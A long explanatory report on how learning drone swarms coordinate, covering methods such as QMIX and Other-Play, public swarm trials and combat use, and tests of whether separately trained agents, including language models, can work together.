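The drones stop improving at 7 points, with both flying the medium pattern. If either now tries the tight pattern alone, both lose 30 points, so they would have to switch together. Suppose each drone experiments in 10% of rounds, choosing equally between its other two patterns. In 400 rounds, they can expect to try the tight pattern together once, while the first drone can expect to try it 18 times with its partner flying medium. Flying tight therefore appears to be worth about −26 points on average. Learners also have to experiment less over time to settle on a pattern, and if each drone experiments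 half as often, joint attempts become four times rarer.

Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observe each other's actions and record the value of every pair of actions. Such a learner can learn that 11 points are available, but it performs much the same because it predicts that its partner will keep behaving as before.

A more optimistic learner may do better. Claus and Boutilier tested learners that judged each action partly by the best result it could bring and partly by what the partner was likely to do. In preliminary tests on a similar game, where two pairs of actions tied for best, these learners found one of the best pairs every time. Purely optimistic learners did badly because each could choose an action from a different pair.

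Rashid and colleagues describe later methods in which an agent learns more from results that are better than expected than from those that are worse, or ignores some of the worse results early in training. This makes sense when a low score comes from a partner trying out an action, but it is dangerous when the score has another cause. If gusts of wind cause crashes on a route and the agent treats the crashes as its partner's mistakes, it will keep choosing that route.

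The trap gets worse as the group grows. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a version for any number of agents, each with one demanding action and two safe ones. A group of ten earns 10 points if all choose the demanding action, 5 if none do and nothing if only some do. If an agent's nine partners choose at random, the demanding action earns 10 points about once in 20,000 attempts, while a safe action earns 5 points about once in 38. The average reward for a safe action is therefore 256 times higher.

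### Splitting the team's value

Value factorisation is one way to handle a huge number of joint actions. It estimates a separate score for each agent and combines the scores into an estimate for the team. In its simplest form, the team's value is the sum of the agents' scores. If each agent then chooses its highest-scoring action, the team gets the combination with the highest estimated value. Ten drones with five actions each together need to compare 50 scores instead of 9.8 million combinations.

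However, a sum can badly misrepresent the value of actions taken together. If the drones try all nine pairs of actions in the climbing game equally often, the best-fitting sum values the tight pair at −9.2 points instead of its true 11, and the wide pair at 8.8 instead of 5, so each drone flies wide.

QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues developed, allows more complicated combinations than a sum. It requires only that raising one agent's score never lowers the team's estimated value:

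∂*Q*<sub>team</sub>/∂*Q<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0 for every agent *i*

A function with this property is called monotonic. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a sum is also monotonic, but QMIX can learn curved relationships as well. During training, a second neural network combines the scores. Its weights can change with the full situation but can never be negative, which guarantees that the function is monotonic. The designers can discard this network after training because each drone needs only its own scores.

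The climbing game does not fit even this looser form. When the second drone flies tight, the first earns 11 points by flying tight and −30 by flying medium, so its score for tight would have to be higher than its score for medium. When the second drone flies medium, the first earns −30 by flying tight and 7 by flying medium, so its score for tight would have to be lower. One pair of scores cannot satisfy both conditions. Rashid and colleagues say that, in general, QMIX cannot represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at the same moment.

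QMIX may still choose well in such a task, because it only has to rank the best action first. But *MAVEN* (2019) proves that more experimenting, a common remedy when learners get stuck, can make QMIX less likely to learn the best action in a given time. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues, however, that QMIX works well on any task that researchers can treat as pure cooperation, even if they could also describe it as a competition.

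The restriction applies to simultaneous choices, so drones can sometimes avoid it by acting in turn. A relay that has to guess whether the scout is about to enter the valley faces a problem like the climbing game. If the relay can see the scout go in before choosing, its scores can depend on that observation, and hovering over the ridge becomes clearly the better choice. The scout still has to enter the valley before it has a link, which is easier to learn if a short wait there reduces its reward only slightly.

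### Working out who helped

Counterfactual credit addresses the problem of the drone that flies in circles but still shares the reward. The training program compares the team's estimated value with what it would have been, on average, if one agent had chosen differently and the others had acted the same. This resembles measuring the agent's marginal contribution, except that the comparison assumes the agent did something else, not that it was absent.

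In the earlier example of two drones searching for crates, the pair finds 10 crates if both search area A, and 14 if the second drone searches area B instead. Suppose the second drone's current policy chooses each area equally often, so the average is 12. Its credit is then 10 − 12 = −2 for choosing A and 14 − 12 = +2 for choosing B. The second drone therefore learns to search a different area from the first, even though both receive the same reward.

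This does not remove the trap in the climbing game. While both drones choose at random, the first drone's average credit is −2.9 for flying tight and +5.1 for flying wide. The calculation correctly separates the drone's effect from its partner's, but flying tight is a bad choice when the partner chooses at random.

The best-known method of this kind, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, trains one central network to estimate the value of all the agents' actions together. Rashid and colleagues consider this impractical for more than a handful of agents.

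### Learning in large groups

Mean-field methods make large groups manageable by replacing a drone's neighbours with their average. Physicists use the same idea to describe how a particle responds to the average effect of those around it. A drone with 100 neighbours, each with five possible actions, would otherwise have to consider 5<sup>100</sup> combinations of their actions, a number with 70 digits. Instead, it considers only the share of its neighbours taking each action, which is five numbers however many neighbours there are.

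Averaging the neighbours' behaviour works best when they are interchangeable and only their overall effect matters, as when a drone chooses the least crowded route or radio channel. It works badly when one neighbour has a special role. If 99 neighbours are searching and one is relaying their reports, losing the relay changes the average by only 1%, but the group may lose nearly everything it has found. The average can also be an action that no neighbour is taking. If half the neighbours turn left around a tower and half turn right, their average direction is straight into the tower.

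### Results in simulation

Some researchers write rules for part of the agents' behaviour so that the agents have less to learn. *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a finite state machine, a standard device in which an agent is always in one of a few named states and rules limit which state it can move to next. The states include searching, escaping and supporting a teammate.

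When an agent follows fixed rules, the conditions for two of them can be met at once. A drone might have one rule to turn back when its battery is low and another to help any teammate that calls. When both apply, it may switch back and forth every second or get stuck in one state. Dong and colleagues replace the fixed conditions with a neural network that calculates a probability for each permitted change of state, and the agent makes the most probable one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to improve the results. They report that this hybrid of fixed states and learned choices outperformed other methods.

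The hybrid makes behaviour easier to follow, because an operator can see which state a drone is in and knows from the written rules which states may come next. But the rules don't explain why a drone made a particular change, because a neural network still determines that.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) divide the work differently, between two trained networks in a simulated pursuit game. One assigns pursuers to evaders, and the other plans each pursuer's path. The assignment network is rewarded for how much each new assignment improves the group's expected result, so it gets a smaller reward for sending a second pursuer after an evader than for sending the first. The two networks interact more often when the situation is uncertain.

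In experiments with 20 to 40 agents, the pursuers won about 90% of games, a higher share than with the other methods Wu and colleagues tried. The evaders were faster but followed a fixed formula rather than learning. A single central network made the assignments, so the method depends more on communication than one in which each agent decides alone. Forty agents are also few compared with the hundreds of drones a brigade may soon use.

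Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in a strategy game in which a separate learner controls each unit. QMIX did better than separate Q-learners, counterfactual credit and simply summing the units' scores. Its advantage was especially large on harder tasks and in teams with several types of unit. However, the learners fought only against the game's own hand-written program.

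All these scores depend on the opponent as well as the team. A learning team can become very good at exploiting the habits of one fixed program, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do against an enemy that changes its methods. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), in a survey from the Army Research Laboratory, warn that learned teams are brittle when goals, capabilities or team members differ from those in training. Most simulations keep the team's members and capabilities fixed, so the agents get no practice with such changes. They also object that researchers often call a team coordinated merely because it succeeded. A team whose members each follow a good fixed routine may score as well as a coordinated one until the mission changes, and then fail because its members never learned to respond to one another.

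### When learning happens

Learning before deployment is the easiest to arrange, because a collision in a simulator wastes only computing time. Sharma and colleagues trained their agents for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps each. If each step took one second with real drones, the training would take about 29 days of continuous flying, or more than 2,000 flights of 20 minutes, for a game of tag with four players in an empty space. The policy is fixed before the drones leave. The weakness of this approach is that the drones have practised only what the designers put in the simulator.

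Between missions, a unit can combine the records from its drones, train a new policy on them and load it before the next flight. Combining the records restores some of the full information available in the simulator, since one drone may have recorded what another could not see. But drones that crash or come down in enemy territory often leave incomplete records. If a route is safe nine times in ten and only the returning drones supply data, the route will look safe every time. The records also contain no results for actions that the drones never took under the old policy. If the unit updates only half the drones, those drones must work with partners they did not train with. After every update, the unit must also decide how much testing to repeat.

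Learning during a mission is much harder because each experiment has real consequences, a drone gathers only a few examples, and its partners may be changing their policies at the same time. Rashid and colleagues suggest that QMIX could continue training with limited communication. Each agent would send its scores to a central program and receive corrections. The agents would send less data than if they shared everything they observe, but they would still need a working link.

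Drones can adapt during a mission without learning in this sense. The agents in QMIX remember earlier observations, so they can respond differently as events unfold even though their networks stay the same. The agents in Riedl's guessing game also changed their guesses in response to earlier rounds while the language model stayed fixed. A drone that was trained on many kinds of radio failure could detect that its messages are going unanswered and climb to relay for others, using the policy it had at take-off. Engineers can examine such a policy before the flight, but they cannot examine every series of events it might meet. If the enemy uses a kind of jamming that no simulation included, the drone's memory may not help, and its unit may have to wait for the records of the drones that return.

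## How much coordination has been shown outside simulation?

One operator has controlled more than 100 real drones at once, but the best-documented groups with learned policies had eight members or fewer. The number of drones is a poor measure of coordination, since the thousands in a large light show only follow pre-programmed paths. A demonstration is better evidence if its organisers explain which decisions the drones made themselves and whether they used learned policies to make them. Its value as evidence also depends on whether anyone jammed the radio links and who measured the result.

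### Perdix and OFFSET

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. According to the US Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration*, the drones made collective decisions, adapted their formation and could carry on as members joined or left. William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, described them as sharing "one distributed brain". The drones worked out their own formation, but FlightGlobal reported that an operator chose their mission and could predict how the swarm would behave.

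Roper also claimed that every Perdix communicated with every other, which makes 5,253 pairs. His office hoped to build the drones in batches of up to 1,000, and a batch that size would have about 95 times as many pairs. The announcement gives no figures for lost messages or collisions, and no comparison with the same drones flying separately. It does report that the drones withstood ejection from a fighter at Mach 0.6 and −10 °C.

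DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) held six field experiments between 2017 and 2021 with small aircraft and backpack-sized ground robots. Its goal was to let infantry units use upwards of 250 drones in a city (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). Human commanders assigned "swarm tactics", algorithms for carrying out a commander's intent, and the vehicles executed them.

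For the last experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two contractors combined fleets totalling more than 300 vehicles, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator controlled a swarm of 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. A simulated drone cannot hit a wall or lose its radio link unless a programmer has included that possibility, so only the 130 real drones are evidence about how physical machines coordinate. DARPA's announcement lists the abilities that the swarms demonstrated but gives no rates of success or collision.

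### Learned policies on real quadrotors

The clearest evidence of learned coordination comes from university laboratories using small four-rotor drones. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Batra, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to turn a drone's observations of itself and its neighbours directly into motor commands. The reward favoured reaching a place in the formation and penalised collisions. The researchers then loaded a trained network onto up to eight real drones without further training.

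In one test, two teams of four drones swapped places by flying through each other. They reached up to 4 m/s, while the same drones reached only 1 m/s with a conventional avoidance program. However, they relied on a motion-capture system in the room that measured their positions and sent updates 100 times a second. An army could not set up such a system over a battlefield.

In simulation, groups of eight drones had 0.02 collisions per drone per minute. With 128 drones, the rate rose to 8.63. Extra training with 128 drones cut it to 1.37, which is still about one collision per drone every 44 seconds. Batra and colleagues attribute much of this to chain reactions, in which one collision pushes drones into others.

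The loss in performance from simulation to hardware is unknown. The real drones used a much smaller network, with about 1,000 parameters, to suit their simple processors. Batra and colleagues saw some of them collide, recover and fly on, but their main text gives no collision rate for the real flights. Measuring that rate need not take long. If a collision between two drones counts as one, the simulated rate is about one collision every 12 minutes for a group of eight. If a real group of eight flew for 40 minutes without a collision, that would be fairly good evidence that its rate was no worse than in simulation.

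In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) flew up to six drones indoors and outdoors without a motion-capture system, at up to 2 m/s and with all sensing and computing on board. Each drone broadcast its position and velocity 50 times a second and took account of its two nearest neighbours, so the group still relied on radio.

Chiu and colleagues also used a control barrier function, but only during training. The function penalised the network for actions that a safety filter would have corrected, and the drones then flew without the filter. In simulation, this training raised the share of runs in which all eight drones swapped places safely from 14% to 48%. The method makes collisions less likely but does not provide the guarantee that a filter running during flight would.

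Their results also show that most drones can arrive safely even when the whole group rarely does. On an easier simulated course, 97.5% of drones in groups of eight arrived safely, and all eight arrived in 88% of runs. In groups of 24, 88.2% of drones arrived safely, but all 24 arrived in only 16% of runs. If the drones had failed independently, all 24 would have arrived in about 5% of runs, so the failures were clustered, as they would be when two drones hit each other. This result might be acceptable for a search that can tolerate losses, but not for a task that needs every drone.

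In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), five real drones flew indoors and outdoors without exchanging messages. Each carried a laser scanner and reflective tape that helped the others recognise it. One drone, the leader, knew the destination and followed a conventional planner. The other four had learned to stay near the group, keep a safe distance and avoid obstacles, but could not tell which drone was the leader. When the leader moved off, its neighbours moved to stay close to it, and the rest followed them.

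The designers left out a common flocking rule, matching the average velocity of one's neighbours. If a follower saw four others, including the leader, the leader would contribute only a quarter of that average, so the follower might miss a sudden turn. This design gives a radio jammer no messages to block, although an enemy could still try to dazzle the scanners.

*Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026) uses a method that could measure the loss on real hardware. It trains drones in a simple simulator, moves them to a more detailed one, and counts every contact between drones or with the floor. It also multiplies flight time by the number of drones to allow a fair comparison between large and small teams. Because the detailed simulator stands in for reality, the test cannot reveal a problem that both simulators leave out. Batra's simulator, for example, left out the air that a drone's rotors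 push down onto others below, though the real drones coped with it.

### British, AUKUS and American trials

Armed forces have recently tested smaller groups than OFFSET's, partly to let soldiers use them. Janes (2021) reported a British demonstration in which three operators managed 20 drones supplied by a group of companies led by Blue Bear Systems Research. The drones made more than 220 flights in two weeks, an average of about 11 each.

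The British Army's current test bed has eight aircraft. In September 2026, Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, announced that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with it. Two industry teams, one of them Blue Bear, had demonstrated competing systems so that the Army could judge how well they performed typical battlefield tasks. Dstl ran the project, so its account is not independent, and it did not report how the systems performed when links were jammed or aircraft failed.

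Companies ran the earlier demonstration with 20 aircraft, while Army operators now fly the eight-aircraft test bed themselves and have more trials planned for 2026 and 2027. The smaller number is therefore not necessarily a step backwards, but the test bed does not show that the number of drones a force can coordinate has grown. Forces News reports that a minister described the project as delivering "land drone swarms", although the swarm so far consists of aircraft. Dstl claims only that the technology could also suit ground vehicles and boats.

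Britain has also tested swarms with the United States and Australia, its partners in the AUKUS defence agreement. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, the main achievement of the AWE26 trial was a system that let the three countries' swarms share data instantly. Sharing data makes cooperation possible, but a swarm can receive another's map without changing its own search. Comparing the swarms' results with and without the shared data would show whether they had cooperated.

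In January 2026, the US Department of War released a video of a test in its Swarm Forge programme. One soldier supervised three drones as they attacked separate targets with live munitions, according to the Polish technology publication CHIP. Auterion's Nemyx software ran on each drone and assigned targets by priority. Auterion's chief executive claims that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. There are only six ways to pair three drones with three targets, so the test provides little evidence of how the software would divide work among hundreds of drones.

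CHIP also reports that each drone would continue its task after losing all contact with the operator. This would help under jamming, but it would not keep the group coordinated if the drones also lost contact with one another.

### Combat use in Ukraine

Ukrainian units already use some of these systems in combat, although most of the public evidence comes from the manufacturers and their customers. Pasika, made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, lets drones fly themselves to an area chosen in advance and circle there, communicating by radio, until the operator gives them targets. The Straits Times cites a National Guard operator who found Pasika highly effective against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. The drones coordinate while flying to the area and circling, but a person makes the later decisions, so this is closer to deconfliction than to cooperation.

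Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, had its first reported combat success in September 2025 with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator found a target with the scout, and the bombers then attacked it automatically. This comes closer to synergy because the drones have different roles that depend on one another. But people had assigned those roles in advance, and the account includes no comparison with three drones flown separately.

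Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many under persistent electronic warfare. They acknowledge that they develop such systems. If the figure is right, Ukrainian units find the software useful enough to keep flying with it. The figure is much weaker evidence of coordination, because Fink and Westlake do not separate missions with several cooperating drones from missions with one. The count also begins more than a year before the reported success of the three-drone team.

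The size of an attack is even weaker evidence of coordination between drones. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but hundreds of pilots working to a timetable could look much the same from the ground. The newspaper also credits Israel with the first combat swarm, used in Gaza in 2021, but says it is unclear how those drones communicated.

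### Do fleets learn from combat?

The published examples of learning between missions mainly concern recognition. *Developing drone technology for future warfare* (2026) describes ANVIL, a British system that helps drones interpret images. Operators can use it to retrain the image software within 24 hours to identify new targets or cope with changed conditions. Three Army units are receiving the equipment. Dstl considers it an important step towards swarms, but retraining image software does not teach drones how to cooperate, such as when to relay a partner's signal.

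Fink and Westlake claim that Swarmer can use verified data, including battlefield reports and satellite images, to improve recognition, situational awareness and reliability, but they give no measurements from before and after such an update. They also describe how Ukrainian forces have learned how reliable information must be before they act on it. Many of these practices are unique to one unit or system. This is useful learning by people rather than by the fleet. Neither source gives evidence that combat data has improved navigation or cooperation.

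Cooperation is harder than recognition to learn from combat records because each useful example needs data from several drones at once. One flight can supply thousands of images for training a recognition program, even if the other drones never return. Suppose each drone independently has a 70% chance of bringing back a usable record. A group of three would return a complete set after about 34% of missions, and a group of eight after fewer than 6%.

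To show that cooperation had improved, engineers would have to update only the coordination policy and compare results on similar missions. If they also updated the image software, the drones might succeed more often because they recognised more objects.

### Small groups and large claims

The largest figures often include simulated drones, company tests or hopes for the future.

| System | Real drones | Larger figure | What the larger figure refers to |
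|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon's OFFSET swarm | 130 | 160 | Includes 30 simulated drones |
| Batra and colleagues' learned policies | 8 | 128 | Simulation |
| Swarmer | 3 in combat | 25 | Company tests |
| An earlier British Army trial | 6 | 40 or more | An engineer's hope |

In the last of these, one person flew all six drones, according to the British Army. That meets a common definition of a swarm but not a strict one. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), the defence institute RUSI says people often discuss swarms with little understanding of what is possible today, yet it defines a swarm as the software and equipment that let one operator control several machines. That definition could include drones that never communicate with each other.

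Budgets are growing much faster than the published evidence. The Spider's Web article *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna* reports that the Pentagon's draft budget for 2027 gives its autonomous warfare group nearly $54 billion, roughly 240 times this year's budget of about $226 million.

DARPA's latest programme in this field, *DICE*, will run tests only in simulation. Announced in April 2026, it aims to let different kinds of AI agents form teams without a central controller and keep working if some fail, fall under enemy control or pursue the wrong goals. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) describes the programme as starting with fundamental science. Most tests in the first phase will involve no enemy. The second phase concentrates on attacks against the agents and the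 information they receive, rather than on the network that connects them, so it may reveal little about jamming.

DICE does have one advantage over most of the field trials, because a separate team will build the simulation and run the tests. The organisations in that team are not allowed to help develop the systems being tested.

Better results than any of these may be secret. An army that could coordinate 100 drones under jamming would have good reason to conceal it, because even a published failure rate could help an enemy. The lack of public evidence therefore does not show that large groups fail. But failures are kept secret too, and armed forces and companies usually choose which successes to announce.

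Some Ukrainian analysts, who may know of unpublished work, think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that connect them are hard to expand. DARPA's decision to begin with basic science also suggests that nobody in the Pentagon has secretly solved the problem. This decision is only weak evidence, because people in one secret programme may not know what another has achieved.

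## Can systems built and trained separately work together?

Systems built and trained separately can work together, but success with their own training partners is poor evidence that they will. Suppose two companies each train supply robots to pass one another on a narrow path. One company's robots learn to keep left, and the other's learn to keep right. In each company's own tests, the robots get past each other every time. But when robots from the two companies meet, both move to the same side of the path and block each other.

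Neither company could have found the problem by testing its own robots for longer. Keeping left is a convention, a choice that works only if others make the same one, and learning agents often reach a convention by accident. If the robots happen to pass on the left slightly more often early in training, keeping left earns slightly more reward, so they choose it more often, until they always do. Unlike the climbing game, where learners missed the single best result, this problem has two equally good results, and each company's robots reach a different one. Game theorists call this difficulty equilibrium selection.

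If each company's robots settle on a side at random, two companies will disagree half the time. If the robots' behaviour depends on ten such choices, the chance that two companies agree on all ten is 1 in 1,024.

Researchers measure how well separately trained agents work together by comparing two scores. The self-play score is what agents achieve with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score is what they achieve with partners from a separate training run. A large gap means the agents rely on conventions their new partners do not share.

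In zero-shot coordination, separately trained agents must work together with no chance to practise together or exchange plans. Their designers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on conventions for the particular task. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins a team it does not know and learns how its members behave while working with them. Ad hoc teamwork assumes less about the partners, who need not have prepared for a stranger, but it usually needs more time. A drone that passes an ally's drone once in a valley faces a zero-shot coordination problem, while a drone on loan to another unit for a week faces an ad hoc teamwork problem.

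### How Other-Play removes arbitrary conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a training method in which systems gain nothing by relying on arbitrary conventions. Suppose the narrow path runs up a hill. Two robots earn 10 points if they pass without stopping and nothing if they block each other. They earn 9 if the robot coming downhill pulls off the path and waits, and 8 if the one going uphill waits, because starting again uphill takes more energy.

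In ordinary training, both robots learn to keep left or both learn to keep right, and they earn 10 points. In Other-Play, the training program mirrors one robot's view of the path and its movements in half of the practice meetings. A robot that always keeps left then meets a partner that in effect keeps right half the time, so it averages 5 points. The rule that the downhill robot waits still earns 9, because mirroring does not change which way is downhill. Two companies that train this way can therefore arrive at the same rule without discussing it.

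Let *J* be the average total reward that two policies earn together. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest *J*(π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>). Other-Play looks for those with the highest average of

*J*(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>))

where φ is a relabelling, such as the mirror image, that leaves the task unchanged. The program picks φ at random from all such relabellings.

Hu and colleagues first tested this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the nine identical levers match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Agents trained by self-play scored 1 with their training partners but failed completely with agents from other training runs. Agents trained by Other-Play all chose the 0.9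 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest, and scored 0.9 with any agent trained the same way.

Training with varied partners prepares an agent for several conventions instead of removing them. A robot that has practised with both keep-left and keep-right partners can watch which way a stranger starts to move and then choose the free side. This works only if the stranger's convention becomes clear early enough and the stranger resembles one of the training partners. If all the partners learn together, they may settle on the same side, and the robot gains no experience of the other. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents, but these did not achieve high cross-play scores. They later realised that this approach could not have solved the lever game either.

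### Scores in Hanabi

The usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another a limited number of hints about colour or number, and try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from one to five, for up to 25 points. Partners who share conventions can also use a hint to suggest what to do with a card, which lets them convey far more than its colour or number.

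Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by each of four methods, with three runs of each of four network designs. In the methods that used Other-Play, each agent saw the colours shuffled differently, because swapping the colours does not change the game. Two of the methods also trained the agents to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
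|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict how well the agents will play with partners they didn't train with. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second". Card prediction alone raised the cross-play score more than Other-Play alone did, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on facts about the cards instead of private signals.

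Some arbitrary conventions survive Other-Play. Shuffling the colours stops an agent from giving red a secret meaning, but the agent can still use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that Other-Play can leave several equally good solutions that do not work together. On the hill path, this would happen if both waiting rules earned 9 points. A further rule could break the tie, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

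Other-Play also needs a list of the relabellings that leave the task unchanged. Such a list is easy to write for card colours but hard for a battlefield, where mirroring a valley, for example, changes the task if the enemy holds only one side of it.

Agents that cooperate well with other machines may also do better with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Even with the Other-Play agent, 45% of games ended early because of too many mistakes, compared with 85% with the self-play agent.

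### Results from 2025 and 2026

A cross-play test usually pairs agents from several runs of one program, which is easier than pairing agents from different companies. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) calls it an easy substitute for testing with completely different agents or people. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much using a single program matters for Other-Play. They wrote 22 versions of the training program, varying details that two engineering teams might choose differently, and ran each eight times. Half the versions produced weak agents, which the researchers discarded. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

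This is encouraging for manufacturers that agree on a training method but write their own software. However, one research team wrote all the versions and tested only one game and one method. Rival manufacturers may not agree on a method.

The agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* can play in groups of different sizes and with agents trained for other group sizes. A swarm would need a similar ability, because it loses members during a mission. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agent scores at least 20 with copies of itself in groups of two to four, and about 18 in groups of five.

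Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models that had no special training for Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced human players score about 18 to 23. A team that mixed two models scored between the scores that the weaker and stronger models got when playing with copies of themselves. The models were therefore less skilful than specialised self-play agents but much more compatible, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same human writing. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) note that these scores include points from games that teams lost, which researchers usually count as zero. They say the best specialised methods for zero-shot coordination score above 24.

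Hayler and colleagues used simpler games to find out why newer language models fail to work together. In one, the first player sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from the second player. The first player can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. The second player then guesses the animal. Both gain 10 points if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. Partners who agree on what the light means can score 10, but strangers have no such agreement, so the first player should remove the wall, which leaves them with 5.

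In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light to mean "cat", and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guessed "dog". Gemini's written reasoning included the point that neither meaning was inherently preferable, yet each model treated its own choice as the usual one. Even identical models can misunderstand each other. A pair of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast models averaged −0.75 points and failed in 53% of games.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short set of written principles telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions. Pairs of Grok and pairs of GPT-5.2 now removed the wall every time and earned 5 points. The same principles lowered scores in a similar game with ten rounds, where players can agree on a signal as they go. Pairs of Grok fell from an average of 95.8 points to 50, and pairs of GPT-5.2 from 82.7 to 50, because both kept giving up points for certainty.

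Better models do not reliably solve the problem. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

Narrow passages can be easier because the agents get more than one attempt. In another of the games, two agents had to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle section had room for only one. Pairs of Grok never failed, and pairs of GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games. Real vehicles can still get stuck, even when they come from the same company and have compatible equipment. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first.

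### What common standards settle

Manufacturers and allies can remove some of the uncertainty about one another's machines by agreeing on common standards.

A common message format specifies what the numbers in a message mean. If a drone reports its height as 150 in metres and the receiver reads it as feet, the receiver places the drone more than 100 metres too low. Identification signals show whose machine it is, provided the machine answers and the signal is genuine. A shared map shows where things are, and can give each object one number so that two reports of the same truck are not counted as two trucks. The data-sharing system in the AUKUS trial offers this kind of help.

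Intent is harder to share than position or speed. A circling drone may be searching, waiting for orders or trying to regain a lost link, and its position and speed look the same in each case. A message can include the drone's next destination, but a learned policy may choose only one action at a time and have no further plan to report.

Standards also don't settle priorities. Two allies can use the same standard scale of urgency and each mark its own search as most urgent, so a commander or an agreed rule has to decide which search goes first.

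A standard can include conventions for situations its writers foresee. The rules of the air, for example, require pilots approaching head-on to turn right. Learned conventions are harder to include because the systems' designers may not know they exist. Hu and colleagues tabulated how partners responded over 1,000 games to work out what the Hanabi agents' hints meant. A drone manufacturer might likewise discover only after such a study that its drones descend slightly to signal others to take over their search area, while another company's drones would detect only a change of height.

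### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon has tried for several years to make different companies' machines work together. In November 2024, its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, chose seven companies to connect the thousands of machines it was buying under its Replicator programme. Defense News' *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) reports that three were to write software to coordinate aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and four were to build a more robust command network.

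About 14 months later, the unit began the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a new effort with a similar aim. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for vehicles of any make. ExecutiveGov reports that the department wants machines to work as a single unit under one operator, even if they were not designed to cooperate.

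The Defense Innovation Unit runs the competition with the Navy and the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group and offers up to $100 million in awards. Companies had until 25 January 2026 to apply. Those selected go through increasingly difficult stages called sprints, and any company that fails one is eliminated. Successful companies can receive contracts to supply the software on a large scale.

The competition's first stage involves only software, and live vehicles come later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*. The newspaper describes one entry in which Applied Intuition would supply the operator's interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would supply the software that controls the drones. People familiar with the competition said an OpenAI model would only translate spoken commands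 into digital instructions.

One of the Pentagon's sample commands is to move all groups of uncrewed boats 5 kilometres east. An orchestrator can translate this into each manufacturer's format and give every boat a destination. But if two groups meet in a narrow channel, it also has to decide which goes first or leave that to the boats' own conventions. The published descriptions do not specify which it would do.

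The competition was supposed to last six months, but ExecutiveGov later reported that it was still under way. Evaluators test entries on live systems and judge whether each one reduces the operator's workload and can connect different kinds of vehicle. The department plans to publish results only when the competition ends.

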